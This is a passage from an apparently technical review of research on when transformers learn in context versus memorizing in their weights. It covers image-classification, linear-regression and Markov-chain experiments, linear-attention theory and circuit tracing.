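These swaps show that the change is in the first half of the network. They don't show whether it is in the first-layer heads or the input embeddings, but the measured attention patterns suggest it is in the heads.

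In the finished network, the first layer matters because of what it supplies to the second. Removing the first layer's direct contribution to the output reduced accuracy on the context-constrained test only from 98.7% to 98.5%. Accuracy fell to 57.5% when the experimenters removed its contribution to the keys, which determine what the second layer matches, and to 59.3% when they instead removed its contribution to the values, which determine what the second layer copies.

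This dependence is surprising because a one-layer transformer trained on the same data learned CIWL just as well, without ever learning in context. The two-layer network therefore ended up with a more complex circuit than the task requires. Someone who looked only at its second layer at the end of training would still find what had been an induction head, but that wouldn't show which algorithm the whole network runs.

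The second-layer heads are also hard to interpret one at a time. On average, they all seem to do the same thing, but their attention can differ considerably on individual sequences. Sharpening one head's attention improved its accuracy when the other heads were switched off, but often made the complete network worse. Singh and colleagues suspect that the heads store the 12,800 pairings in overlapping form, but describe their evidence as preliminary.

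### Why the losing strategy appears at all

Singh and colleagues tested two possible explanations for why in-context learning appears before CIWL replaces it, and their results supported neither. The first was that CIWL can develop only from an existing in-context circuit. When they prevented the first-layer heads from attending to the previous token, in-context learning never appeared, but CIWL developed much as usual. The second was that the initial weights happen to contain most of an induction head. They identified the three first-layer heads that in-context learning depended on and retrained from the same initial weights with those heads switched off. In-context learning still appeared, slightly later, using other heads.

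Singh and colleagues' explanation is that the developing CIWL strategy supplies part of the in-context circuit. To test this, they shuffled the labels between sequences so that only in-context learning could solve the task. A network trained from scratch on these data got stuck at a loss of log 2, the value for guessing between the two labels in the context. In-context learning was harder to acquire when it was the only strategy that worked. When they gave the network the second layer from the end of an ordinary run and kept that layer fixed, the network learned quickly.

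That second layer might have helped because it had passed through an in-context phase. The experimenters therefore trained another network on sequences that CIWL could solve and in-context learning could not. Second layers from this run also made in-context learning possible, but only if they were taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. Earlier ones had presumably not developed enough, and later ones had become too specialized.

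Timing also matters in the other direction. When Singh and colleagues switched the CIWL-only network to ordinary bursty data early in training, in-context learning appeared and then faded, but when they switched it after CIWL had fully formed, in-context learning never appeared. Whether a network ever learns in context can therefore depend on its earlier training, even if the later data is identical.

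Because of this sharing, the two strategies do not simply compete. Progress on CIWL helps in-context learning through the second layer and opposes it in the first, a mixture of cooperation and competition that Singh and colleagues call *coopetition*. The results also depend on the network's design. In two-layer networks without feedforward layers, in-context learning appeared only when the network learned its own representation of token positions, and not with two standard fixed schemes. When the experimenters added feedforward layers and used 12,800 classes with five drawings each, in-context learning faded and later returned.

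### A minimal model and data that make in-context learning last

Singh and colleagues reduced the interaction to four vectors. Vector **a** stands for the first layer's role in in-context learning, and **d** for its role in CIWL. Vectors **b** and **c** stand for the parts that both strategies share. Training adjusts all four towards target values, marked with an asterisk, by reducing

loss = (E₁ + μ)·E₂ + α·‖**a** ⊗ **d**‖²,

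where E₁ = ‖**a**\* ⊗ **b**\* ⊗ **c**\* − **a** ⊗ **b** ⊗ **c**‖² is the error of in-context learning, and E₂ is the same expression with **d** in place of **a**. The symbol ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, so a strategy's error is small only when all of its parts fit together. Because the two errors are multiplied, perfecting one strategy reduces the need for the other. The last term penalizes having both **a** and **d**, since the first layer can't fully serve both strategies. The constant μ makes in-context learning slightly worse than CIWL even when it is complete.

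The simulations used μ = α = 0.1. Suppose that **b** and **c** are already correct, and choose the scale so that a missing strategy has an error of 1 and the last term equals α when both strategies are complete. The possible outcomes are then:

| In-context learning (**a**) | CIWL (**d**) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | (1 + 0.1) × 1 + 0 = 1.1 |
| complete | absent | (0 + 0.1) × 1 + 0 = 0.1 |
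| complete | complete | (0 + 0.1) × 0 + 0.1 = 0.1 |
| absent | complete | (1 + 0.1) × 0 + 0 = 0 |

In the simulations, **d** has 160 entries and the other vectors have 20, and longer vectors take longer to learn. In-context learning therefore forms first and removes most of the loss. Learning **d** can still reduce the remaining 0.1, and as **d** grows, the last term drives **a** back to zero. With some seeds, the simulation did not leave its initial plateau in the time allowed.

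Reproducing the rise and fall is weak evidence for the model, because its constants were chosen with that outcome in mind. The simulation also showed CIWL's error briefly increasing as in-context learning neared completion. Singh and colleagues then rechecked the transformer's loss curves and found a similar bump, which is stronger evidence for the model.

In the model, if μ is zero, the second row of the table also has a loss of zero, and the faster strategy should remain. In the image task, μ might be above zero because in-context learning has to match the query to a different drawing of the same character, while CIWL matches it to a fixed label. To prevent the fading, Singh and colleagues therefore made the matching image in the context identical to the query. In-context learning then appeared and persisted in the small network. In a 12-layer network, where it would otherwise have begun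 to fade, it showed no sign of declining by the end of the run.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that variation within a class encourages in-context learning. Each class still had 20 drawings, so memorizing the labels was as hard as before. Only the comparison within a sequence became easier. *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (2025) likewise found that exact copies in the context make in-context learning easier to acquire and more accurate. A single copy can be enough, even without burstiness. Ordinary text often repeats tokens exactly, so it may support in-context learning better than Omniglot does, but that alone doesn't show how long the ability lasts in a language model.

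### Growing and looping the layers

The balance also depends on how a network gets its depth. Kapl, Maile and colleagues repeated the Omniglot experiment with two alternatives to a standard 12-layer transformer (*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, 2026). A *grown* network starts with four layers and duplicates its middle four after 50,000 steps and again after 100,000, and the copies then train independently. A *looped* network has only four distinct layers and applies them three times in a row. They trained each design for 40 million steps with four seeds, using only bursty sequences.

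In-context learning again rose early and then declined as in-weights learning improved. The grown and looped networks kept more of it than the standard 12-layer network but did worse on the in-weights test. The grown network trained on the same data as the standard one and had all 12 layers for 99.75% of its training, so a difference only in the first 100,000 steps was enough to change the balance between the two kinds of learning long afterwards. Kapl and colleagues suggest that duplicating or reusing layers that already work with the context makes in-context learning harder to displace, but they did not test this explanation directly.

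An ordinary four-layer network behaved much like the grown one, so starting shallow may matter more than duplication. When the labels changed in every sequence and only in-context learning worked, the four-layer, grown and looped networks all learned in context sooner than the standard 12-layer network. This is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' finding that a 12-layer transformer was better at in-context learning than a 4-layer one. In the 2023 experiments, depth had no consistent effect. Because in-context learning rises and falls during training, which of two networks is better at it can change, and a comparison at a single time may not show which depth favours it.

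Kapl and colleagues grew a language model from four layers to 36 and traced its twelve strongest induction heads back to four heads in the initial network. Two of these, which were already strong before the first duplication, accounted for ten of the twelve. Finding many similar heads in a grown network therefore does not show that training produced each one independently. Removing induction heads generally harmed the grown and looped models more than the standard one, but the researchers trained each design only once at each size, so the variation between seeds is unknown.

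### Training length as part of the regime

The same network trained on the same data can use one strategy after 500,000 steps and another after tens of millions, so a finding about which strategy the data produces applies only to a given training length. Reports that in-context learning persists with regularization or identical images also apply only to the training lengths tested.

Training length also matters when comparing seeds. In the two-layer experiments of Singh and colleagues, networks with different initial weights went through the same sequence of strategies, but in-context learning faded at different times. If researchers compare two such networks after the same number of steps, close to the changeover, one may still copy from the context while the other already answers from memory. The researchers could then mistake a difference in timing for a difference in the algorithm that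 training eventually produces.

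## Linear regression: a threshold in the number of training tasks

In the image experiments, researchers mostly inferred a network's strategy from its accuracy on a few kinds of test sequence. Linear regression allows a closer comparison because the best memorizing predictor and the best generalizing predictor both have exact formulas. Researchers can also easily vary the number of tasks without changing anything else about the data.

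In the experiment of Raventós and colleagues, a task is a vector **w** of eight numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. They draw *M* of these vectors before training and keep them fixed. To make a training sequence, they pick one of the *M* vectors at random, draw 16 new inputs **x**, also vectors of eight normal numbers, and compute y = **w**·**x** + noise for each, where the noise has variance σ² = 0.25. The network predicts each y from the current input and the earlier (**x**, y) pairs. Because the inputs and noise are always new, no sequence repeats, and the *M* vectors are the only thing the network can usefully memorize. The test on new tasks uses new vectors **w** from the same normal distribution.

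### The two ideal predictors

Both ideal predictors estimate **w** from the earlier pairs and multiply the estimate by the new input. They differ in which vectors they allow. The memorizing predictor, dMMSE (short for discrete minimum mean squared error), allows only the *M* training vectors. Its estimate is a weighted average of them:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ**w**ᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − **w**ᵢ·**x**ⱼ)² / 2σ²).

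The inner sum runs over the earlier pairs, so a vector that fits them badly gets almost no weight. The generalizing predictor is ridge regression, which allows every vector but treats those far from zero as less likely, following the normal distribution:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀ**y**.

The rows of X are the earlier inputs, **y** lists their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. Without the term σ²I, this would be ordinary least squares. The term pulls the estimate towards zero, more strongly when the examples are few or noisy.

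A one-dimensional case shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the stored tasks are the slopes w = +1 and w = −1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the only example so far is x = 1, y = 0.4.

1. The slope +1 misses the example by 0.6, so its weight is proportional to exp(−0.36/0.5) ≈ 0.487. The slope −1 misses by 1.4, so its weight is proportional to exp(−1.96/0.5) ≈ 0.020.
2. As shares of the total, these weights are about 96% and 4%. The dMMSE estimate is therefore 0.96 − 0.04 = 0.92.
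3. The ridge estimate is 0.4/(1 + 0.25) = 0.32.

After four such examples, dMMSE gives practically 1, while ridge gives 1.6/4.25 ≈ 0.38. With more examples, ridge approaches 0.4, but dMMSE stays at 1 because no stored slope fits better.

Which estimate is better depends on where the slope came from. The table gives the squared error of each estimated slope after one example at x = 1, averaged over the noise.

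| True slope | dMMSE | Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1 (training tasks) | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 (a new task) | 0.45 | 0.17 |

In general, dMMSE has the lowest possible average error on the training tasks, and ridge has the lowest possible average error on new tasks from the normal distribution. Training measures only the error on the training tasks, so it should favour dMMSE for every finite *M*.

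### Locating the threshold

The main network had eight layers and trained for 500,000 steps of 256 sequences each, or 128 million sequences in total. When it trained on up to about 64 (2⁶) tasks, its error was close to dMMSE's on those tasks and much higher than ridge's on new tasks. With more training tasks, its error moved away from dMMSE's and towards ridge's on both kinds of task. The change was gradual, so the error curves alone do not show a threshold.

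Raventós and colleagues located a threshold by adding data. They kept the same *M* vectors and raised the number of sequences per step from 256 to 512 and then to 1,024. Up to 2¹⁴ = 16,384 tasks, the extra data moved the network towards dMMSE, the memorizing solution. From 2¹⁵ = 32,768 tasks onwards, it moved the network closer to ridge, on the training tasks as well as on new ones. Doubling the number of steps gave the same threshold, between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵. The final behaviour depended on the number of sequences per task, so halving the batch and doubling the steps, or the reverse, left it unchanged.

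After a certain amount of training, this network therefore stops matching dMMSE at 64 tasks. The threshold is the number of tasks above which further training makes the network more like ridge. At 2¹⁰ = 1,024 tasks, which is below the threshold, the network did better than dMMSE on new tasks but not as well as ridge, and training on more data would have made it less like ridge.

Raventós and colleagues infer that the gradual change would become sharp with unlimited data per task. This is an extrapolation, because they increased the main network's data only fourfold. But a lack of training alone can't easily explain the reversal. If it did, more training would have moved the network towards dMMSE on both sides of the threshold.

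They also tested the networks on tasks halfway between two training vectors. In eight dimensions, these midpoints are usually far from any training vector. With 2⁵ training tasks, the network did about as badly as dMMSE, but with 2¹⁵ it did as well as ridge.

### A lower training loss was possible

Past the threshold, the network does not minimize its training loss. For any finite number of tasks, dMMSE would have a lower training loss than ridge, but extra training on the same tasks still moved the network towards ridge. In the original run with 32,768 tasks, the network trained on about 3,900 sequences from each task.

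The difference between the two predictors shrinks as *M* grows. With more stored vectors, the weighted average in dMMSE approaches an average over the whole normal distribution, and in the limit it becomes ridge. The network's match with ridge would mean little if the two predictors were already almost identical at the threshold, but at 2¹⁵ tasks dMMSE was still clearly worse than ridge on new tasks, while the network was about as good as ridge.

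Perhaps the transformer stored the vectors imprecisely. To test this, Raventós and colleagues replaced each stored vector in dMMSE with a small cloud of nearby vectors and chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. This blurred version improved on dMMSE, but the transformer did better still with 2¹³ or more training tasks, so imprecise storage of this simple kind can't explain its performance.

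The result limits a common account of in-context learning, in which a trained network performs Bayesian inference over the tasks in its training data. That account describes the network well below the threshold, but above it the network behaves as if any vector from the normal distribution could be a task, although its training data contained only a finite list. Raventós and colleagues suggest that something in the training process favours ridge regression without an explicit penalty, and they report that networks trained on many tasks end up in the same low-loss region as networks trained on unlimited tasks.

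### How long the network stays close to ridge

A smaller network, with four layers and vectors half as long, had a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. When Raventós and colleagues trained this network for longer with fewer tasks than the threshold, it first approached ridge and then moved away towards dMMSE, much as in-context learning rose and fell on the Omniglot task.

When the number of training tasks, *M*, was at most 2¹⁰, the network came closest to ridge after a number of steps proportional to about *M*^0.47. Doubling the number of tasks therefore delayed this point by a factor of about 1.4. With more than 2¹⁰ tasks, the network was still getting closer to ridge when training ended after two million steps, long after the formula predicted that it would start moving away.

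The break supports the idea that training itself proceeds differently with many tasks, as does the fact that eight times as much data did not move the small network's threshold. But the learning rate fell to zero by the end of each run, and a network can hardly change its algorithm when its updates are very small. A network might still turn towards dMMSE in a much longer run with a steady learning rate.

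### What moves the threshold

The threshold depends on the network and the training method as well as on the data.

| Change | Effect on the threshold |
|---|---|
| Task dimension of 8, 16 or 32 | About 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ or 2¹⁶ tasks |
| More weight decay | Lower |
| Longer vectors inside the network | Higher in the small network, unchanged in the main one |
| More layers | Higher in the small network |
| Task vectors from a Laplace distribution instead of a normal one | Still between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ |

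To compare dimensions, Raventós and colleagues used a 12-layer network, gave it two examples per dimension, and increased the noise in proportion to the signal. The threshold was about 2,048 tasks per dimension in all three cases, so it grew linearly with the dimension. The number of stored vectors a memorizing predictor needs to do well on new tasks grows exponentially, because one of them must lie near each new task. With 2²⁰ tasks, about a million, the network stayed equally close to ridge at every dimension tested, while dMMSE moved further from it as the dimension increased.

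Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, favours the generalizing solution, as the penalty on large weights did in the image experiments. But with more weight decay, the networks trained on more tasks than the threshold matched ridge regression less closely. The results for depth and width suggest that a network with more capacity can memorize more tasks before it switches to the generalizing solution. Raventós and colleagues think the main network was already large enough that extra width made no difference.

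### An exact theory for linear attention

Researchers can calculate the transition in a simpler model instead of measuring it. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2025) analyses a single linear attention layer with no feedforward layer. Ordinary attention uses softmax to convert its match scores into positive weights that add up to one. Linear attention uses the raw scores, which makes the mathematics tractable.

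With *d* the dimension and ℓ the number of examples in the input, the prediction simplifies to

ŷ = **x** · Γ**s**, where **s** = (d/ℓ)·Σᵢ yᵢ**x**ᵢ.

Lu and colleagues also include the average of yᵢ² as an extra entry in **s**. Their inputs have a variance of 1/*d*, so **s** is a rough estimate of **w** that becomes accurate with many examples. The matrix Γ contains everything the model learns in training, has about *d*² entries, and stays the same for every input sequence.

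Lu and colleagues let *d* grow without limit, while the number of examples and the number of tasks *k* grow in proportion to *d* and the number of training sequences grows in proportion to *d*². They measured generalization by subtracting the error on training tasks from the error on new ones. This gap is zero for ridge, whose error is the same on both. Without noise, and with very long contexts and very large training sets, the gap for linear attention is

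1 − k/d if k < d, and 0 if k > d.

The transition therefore comes at one task per dimension. Noise makes the gap larger below this point but does not move it.

A two-dimensional example shows why. With a long context and no noise, **s** equals **w**, so training only has to find a matrix Γ that leaves every training task unchanged. Suppose the only task is (1, 0). Many matrices leave it unchanged, and a small penalty on the size of Γ selects the one that keeps the first number and sets the second to zero. Given a new task (0.6, 0.8), the model then estimates (0.6, 0). If the training data also contain the task (1, 1), only the identity matrix leaves both tasks unchanged, and it does the same for every other task. In general, *k* random tasks determine how Γ acts in *k* directions, and the model's estimate of a new task omits the part that lies in the remaining *d* − *k*. On average, that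 part makes up 1 − k/d of the new task's squared length, which is the formula above.

With finite contexts and data, the gap starts to fall steeply around *k* = *d*, though without a sharp corner, and then shrinks roughly in proportion to *d*/*k*. The gap for dMMSE falls far more slowly. Parts of the derivation rest on plausible but unproved steps, which Lu and colleagues support with simulations in about 100 dimensions.

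### Eight tasks or sixteen thousand

For eight-dimensional tasks, this theory predicts the transition at eight training tasks, about 2,000 times fewer than Raventós and colleagues found for their transformer. Both thresholds grow in proportion to the dimension.

Much of the difference probably comes from what each model can memorize. In the two-slope example, the dMMSE estimate after one example at x = 1 is tanh(4y), which jumps from nearly −1 to nearly +1 as y passes through zero. Linear attention can't produce this jump. Because the two slopes are symmetric, the best it can do is multiply y by a fixed number. It can learn which directions the training tasks cover, but it can't pick out one stored task and discard the others. Once the tasks cover every direction, it has nothing specific left to memorize. A transformer with softmax and feedforward layers can come much closer to dMMSE, so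 it can still memorize when there are thousands of tasks.

Linear attention can't express ridge exactly either. The ridge formula inverts a matrix built from the inputs in the current sequence, which corrects for inputs that point mostly in one direction, while linear attention applies the same Γ to every sequence. Four copies of the example x = 1, y = 0.4 also give the same **s** as one copy, but the ridge estimate rises from 0.32 to 0.38.

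The two thresholds are also defined differently. Lu and colleagues' threshold is where the gap between new and training tasks closes, and the other is where extra data starts to move the network towards ridge. A network could have a small gap and still move towards memorization with more training.

Lu and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers with softmax and feedforward layers, in 20, 40 and 80 dimensions. The gap again closed near one task per dimension, or slightly earlier, so linearity can't be the whole explanation. But these networks had only two blocks with one attention head each, and they trained repeatedly on the same 10*d*² sequences, or 64,000 at 80 dimensions, compared with 128 million in the larger experiment. They may have had too little capacity or data to memorize tasks one by one, although the comparison does not isolate the cause.

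A smaller gap isn't always an improvement, either. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) studies outputs that depend on **w**·**x** through a nonlinear function, with one to eight tasks per dimension. It compares two models, and more tasks narrowed the gap for both. The model that learned which features of the input to use mainly got better at new tasks. The other, a kernel method that relies on a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, got better at new tasks but worse at the training tasks, so part of its narrower gap came from a loss of accuracy. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) also uses a model with a fixed similarity measure, which it applies to the regression task of Raventós and colleagues.

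### Following linear attention during training

Lu and colleagues calculate where training ends. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, calculate the path it takes for networks and datasets of finite size. The prediction of linear attention is linear in its weights, so the squared error is a bowl-shaped function of them. Along each principal direction of the bowl, a weight that starts at zero follows

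z(t) = (1 − exp(−Λt))·z\*,

where z\* is its final value and Λ is the curvature of the bowl in that direction. The network learns steep directions first and shallow ones later.

With ten-dimensional tasks and 100 examples per sequence, the model has 110 weights that matter. When Bai and Huang trained it on ten sequences, the training error fell almost to zero while the error on new tasks rose. Ten sequences can constrain at most ten directions in weight space, so the model can fit them with weights that don't work on other sequences. With 100 sequences, the error on new tasks fell throughout training.

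Bai and Huang attribute this to task diversity, but each of their training sequences has its own task, so adding tasks also adds data, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Lu and colleagues vary the two numbers independently and find that the required number of tasks grows with *d*, while the required number of sequences grows with *d*². When Bai and Huang remove the penalty on large weights and simplify the model to *d*² weights, the gap between training and test error peaks at *d*² sequences. This suggests that the outcome in their model depends more on the amount of data than on the variety of tasks.

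With a small penalty on the weights, the bowl-shaped loss also has a single minimum, so linear attention has no second solution to move to later. It therefore can't reproduce the behavior of a transformer trained on fewer tasks than the threshold, which first approaches ridge and then turns to dMMSE.

### Spreading the tasks out

In all these experiments, the new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers on only part of the task space and tested them on the rest. Their tasks are ten-dimensional vectors of length one, which can be pictured as points on a sphere. The training tasks lie within an angle φ of a fixed direction. At φ = 15° they form a small cap around one pole, and at φ = 180° they cover the whole sphere. In the main experiment, every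 training sequence used a new task from the cap, so the number of training tasks was effectively unlimited.

With caps narrower than about 120°, the network did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. From about 120° onwards, it did equally well everywhere, including at the opposite pole. With a noise variance of 0.25, the transition moved to about 135°. Goddard and colleagues trained networks at intervals of 15°, so these figures are approximate. Repeating the experiment with different initial weights and training tasks gave consistent results.

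In ten dimensions, a 120° cap leaves out only about 6% of the sphere's surface, so the network has to extend its solution over a fairly small region. In three dimensions the same cap leaves out 25%, but the transition was still at about 120°, so the proportion covered can't be what decides the outcome. Changing the network's depth between two and ten layers didn't move the transition either. In the earlier experiments, the number of tasks needed did depend on the dimension and, for small networks, on depth.

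As in those experiments, the networks that generalize don't follow the ideal predictor for their training data. Goddard and colleagues argue that a predictor limited to tasks inside the cap can at best choose the one nearest to the true task. For a task at the opposite pole and a cap of 120°, the nearest vector is 60° away, at a squared distance of 1. The transformer's error was close to zero. Even networks trained on caps as small as 45° beat this limit at the opposite pole, so some generalization beyond the cap appears well before the transition.

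With few examples in the input, networks trained on narrow caps predicted tasks from their own cap better than ordinary least squares did, because they had learned roughly where those tasks lie. With many examples, the network trained on the narrowest cap did worse than least squares.

Goddard and colleagues then limited the number of tasks as well and trained 480 networks, with between 4 and 2,048 tasks and caps from 15° to 180°. Counting an error below 0.01 as success, they found three regimes:

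| Training tasks | New tasks inside the cap | Tasks outside the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Fails | Fails |
| Many, close together | Succeeds | Fails |
| Many, widely spread | Succeeds | Succeeds |

They call the first regime in-weights learning, which this report calls a memorizing solution. The number of tasks and their spread also interact, since a few tasks spread over a wide cap have large gaps between them. These networks generalized with far fewer than 2¹⁴ tasks, but they trained on only 7.4 million sequences, and testing for low error after a fixed training time is different from testing the effect of adding data.

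A transformer that succeeds at the opposite pole may still fail on other new tasks. Goddard and colleagues cite a study in which transformers failed on test tasks at right angles to all the training tasks. Similarly, in the linear-attention example, training only on (1, 0) gives the network no information about the second direction. A wide cap around a pole, by contrast, includes tasks with components in every direction, so the training data cover all the components of a new task. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) makes a related idea precise by measuring diversity through the low-dimensional subspaces that contain the training tasks. It shows for a simplified model that enough such diversity allows generalization to regions where the training distribution has zero probability, and it reports similar results for GPT-2-style transformers.

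### Ridge first, dMMSE later

Below the threshold in the number of tasks, the network surprisingly comes close to one of the two solutions during training and then moves away from it. Panwar and colleagues noticed in 2024 that the error on new tasks could fall and then rise during training. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues studied this in detail in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) and named it *transient ridge*. They used a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million weights, eight-dimensional tasks, 16 examples and a noise variance of 0.125. They varied the number of tasks from 1 to 2¹⁵ and trained one more network on unlimited tasks.

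Each larger set of tasks contained all the smaller ones, so every network except the one with unlimited tasks had trained on the first task in the list. Carroll and colleagues therefore used that task to compare all the networks. They recorded each network's predictions on 512 sequences from the task at many points in training, which gave 8,192 numbers per point. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to plot every training run as a path on one two-dimensional map.

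The method did not use dMMSE or ridge, but the second of its two directions corresponds to the difference between them. This is evidence that the two formulas capture a real division in how the networks develop. However, the two directions together account for only 27.5% of the variation.

With few training tasks, the networks went more or less directly to dMMSE. With an intermediate number, their paths bent towards ridge before turning to dMMSE, and the bend grew stronger as the number of tasks approached the threshold. These networks were close to ridge when they did best on new tasks, but by the end of training they had specialized in their training tasks.

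Carroll and colleagues explain the sequence as a changing balance between accuracy and complexity, an idea that *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* also uses. The ridge formula is the same however many tasks there are, while dMMSE must store all *M* vectors. If training favours simple solutions early and gives more weight to accuracy later, ridge should appear first, and dMMSE should replace it once dMMSE's lower loss outweighs its added complexity. With more tasks, dMMSE becomes more complex and its accuracy advantage shrinks, so it should replace ridge later, or not at all before training ends.

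## Markov chains: four algorithms and two thresholds

The regression experiments show which formula a network's predictions match, but not which parts of the network produce those predictions. With Markov chains, researchers wrote down the ideal predictors, found networks that match each one, and then traced the circuits inside those networks.

In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the current one, so a *transition matrix* with one probability for each pair of states describes the whole chain. With ten states, the matrix has 100 entries, but only 90 can vary freely because the probabilities of moving from a given state add up to one. Each chain is one task, so task diversity is the number of different chains in the training data. The network reads a sequence of states and predicts the next one at every position.

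### Four ways to predict the next state

A predictor can retrieve stored chains or estimate the probabilities from the input alone. Either way, it can use single-symbol counts (how often each state occurs) or pair counts (how often one state follows another). Suppose there are two states, A and B, and the sequence so far is A B A B A B A A.

1. **Generalizing from single symbols.** Three of the eight symbols are B, so the probability of B is 3/8. The current state makes no difference.
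2. **Generalizing from pairs.** The current state is A. Of the four symbols that come directly after an A, three are B, so the probability of B is 3/4.
3. **Memorizing with pairs.** Suppose the network has stored two chains. One switches to the other state with probability 0.9 at every step, and the other does so with probability 0.5. The sequence contains six switches and one repeat, which has a probability of 0.9⁶ × 0.1 ≈ 0.053 under the first chain and 0.5⁷ ≈ 0.008 under the second. The first chain therefore gets 87% of the weight, and the probability of B is 0.87 × 0.9 + 0.13 × 0.5 ≈ 0.85.
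4. **Memorizing with single symbols.** In the long run, both chains spend half their time in each state, so the counts of A and B can't tell them apart. Each chain keeps half the weight, and the probability of B is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7.

The fourth predictor uses the single-symbol counts only to weight the stored chains. It then applies their transition probabilities to the current state, which the first predictor ignores.

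In the experiments, the generalizing predictors also add one to every count. With ten states, if the current state has had *n* successors so far and *m* of them were a particular state, the pair-based estimate of that state's probability is (m + 1)/(n + 10). This is the best estimate when all transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand. In the two-state example, the same correction changes 3/4 to 4/6.

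The two pair-based predictors differ most on new chains. If a new chain switches with probability 0.2, the generalizing predictor approaches 0.2 as the sequence grows, but the memorizing one settles on 0.5, the closest value it has stored. On the training chains, the memorizing predictor needs far fewer symbols than the generalizing one. For 128 chains with ten states, Gibson and colleagues calculated that the ideal pair-based memorizing predictor comes close to its best performance after about 100 symbols. The single-symbol memorizing predictor needs about 1,000, and the pair-based generalizing predictor catches up with the best memorizing one only after about 10,000.

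### Single symbols first, then pairs

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers without feedforward layers on Markov chains with two or three states. Every training sequence came from a new chain, so there was no fixed set of chains to memorize. The networks first gave every state the same probability, but soon began predicting from counts of single states in the sequence. After a long plateau, the loss dropped suddenly as they switched to counts of adjacent pairs.

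By the end of training, the networks had formed an induction head that averages over all earlier occurrences of the current state, which Edelman and colleagues call a *statistical induction head*. One-layer transformers never showed the second drop.

Edelman and colleagues varied the kind of chain to test whether learning single-symbol counts first helps or hinders the network in finding the pair-based solution. If every chain spends equal time in all its states, like the two stored chains in the example, single-symbol counts don't help predict the next symbol. Networks trained on such chains learned the pair-based solution much faster, with no long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain. Learning single-symbol counts first therefore seems to delay the pair-based solution. The comparison doesn't fully isolate this effect, because making single-symbol counts more informative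 also reduces how much pair counts can improve the prediction.

When the next state depended on the two previous ones, a network with three heads per layer went through one more stage, moving from single symbols to pairs to triples. Networks with one head per layer got no further than pairs.

*Statistical induction heads* explain how a network can generalize, but not when it memorizes instead. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that the earlier experiment assumes unlimited data and that it doesn't examine what happens when the distribution of chains changes.

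### Training on a fixed list of chains

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, limited the training data to a fixed list of between 4 and 2,048 chains with ten states. Their two-layer transformer matched each of the four predictors under some combination of task diversity and training time. They used two tests to tell the predictors apart:

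- Shuffling a sequence keeps its single-symbol counts but destroys its pair counts. If the predictions change a lot, the network was using pairs.
- On a sequence from a new chain, a memorizing network's predictions should be closer to the training chains than to an equally long list of random chains. A generalizing network's predictions should be about equally close to both.

After 839 training steps, networks trained on more than 64 chains did almost as well on new chains as on the training chains. With 128 chains, the error on new chains fell sharply after about 600 steps and then rose again, while the error on the training chains did not rise. The image and regression experiments showed the same fall and rise.

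Park and colleagues also fitted the network's output as a weighted average of the four predictors. They chose the weights using only sequences from the training chains, but the same weights predicted how the error on new chains would change during training. This is good evidence that a change in the mixture of strategies causes the rise and fall, though it doesn't show that the network contains four separate circuits.

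Changes to the network and to the tokens moved the boundaries between the algorithms. When the network's vectors were made four times as long, pair-based generalization appeared at 1,024 chains, 16 times as many as before. Park and colleagues conclude that larger networks memorize sooner, which leaves the generalizing solution less chance to develop. When each token stood for a whole transition, the network no longer had to combine neighbouring positions to count pairs, and single-symbol memorization disappeared.

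With two-state chains, pair-based generalization almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains in the list. A two-state chain has only two free probabilities, so it is easy to store. But 2,048 random chains also cover the possibilities so densely that a typical new chain is only about 0.01 from a stored one. Memorizing and generalizing predictors should then give nearly the same answers, so it would be hard to tell which one the network uses, and the difference would have little effect on its performance.

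Park and colleagues also found some preliminary evidence inside the networks. They could reconstruct the training chains' transition matrices from the neurons in the feedforward layers while a network was memorizing, but not while it was generalizing from pairs.

### Tracing the four circuits

Gibson and colleagues used nearly the same task to work out the circuits in full. Their main network has two layers, each with one attention head and one feedforward layer, and its residual stream holds 64 numbers per position. They trained it on sequences of 256 symbols from chains with ten states. The same four algorithms appeared, and they persisted across many changes to the network and the data, but one-layer networks learned neither of the pair-based algorithms.

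Because every part of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, researchers can draw the network as a graph in which each edge carries a vector from one part to a later one. With separate edges for the queries, keys and values of the attention heads, this network has 23 edges. Gibson and colleagues traced each circuit as follows:

1. They ran the network on 512 sequences and saved the vector on every edge.
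2. They replaced the vector on one edge with its average over all the sequences, and measured how much the predictions changed.
3. They repeated this for every edge and kept those with a large effect.
4. They ablated all the other edges at once, checked whether the remaining circuit still gave similar predictions, and tried adding or removing single edges.

| Algorithm | First layer | Second layer |
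|---|---|---|
| Generalizing from single symbols | Attention averages the whole sequence, and the feedforward layer turns the average into a prediction | Not needed |
| Memorizing with single symbols | Attention averages the whole sequence, and the feedforward layer combines the average with the current state | The feedforward layer helps retrieve the stored probabilities |
| Generalizing from pairs | Attention copies the previous state | Attention finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what followed |
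| Memorizing with pairs | Attention copies the previous state, and the feedforward layer encodes each pair | Attention averages the encoded pairs, and the feedforward layer decodes the result |

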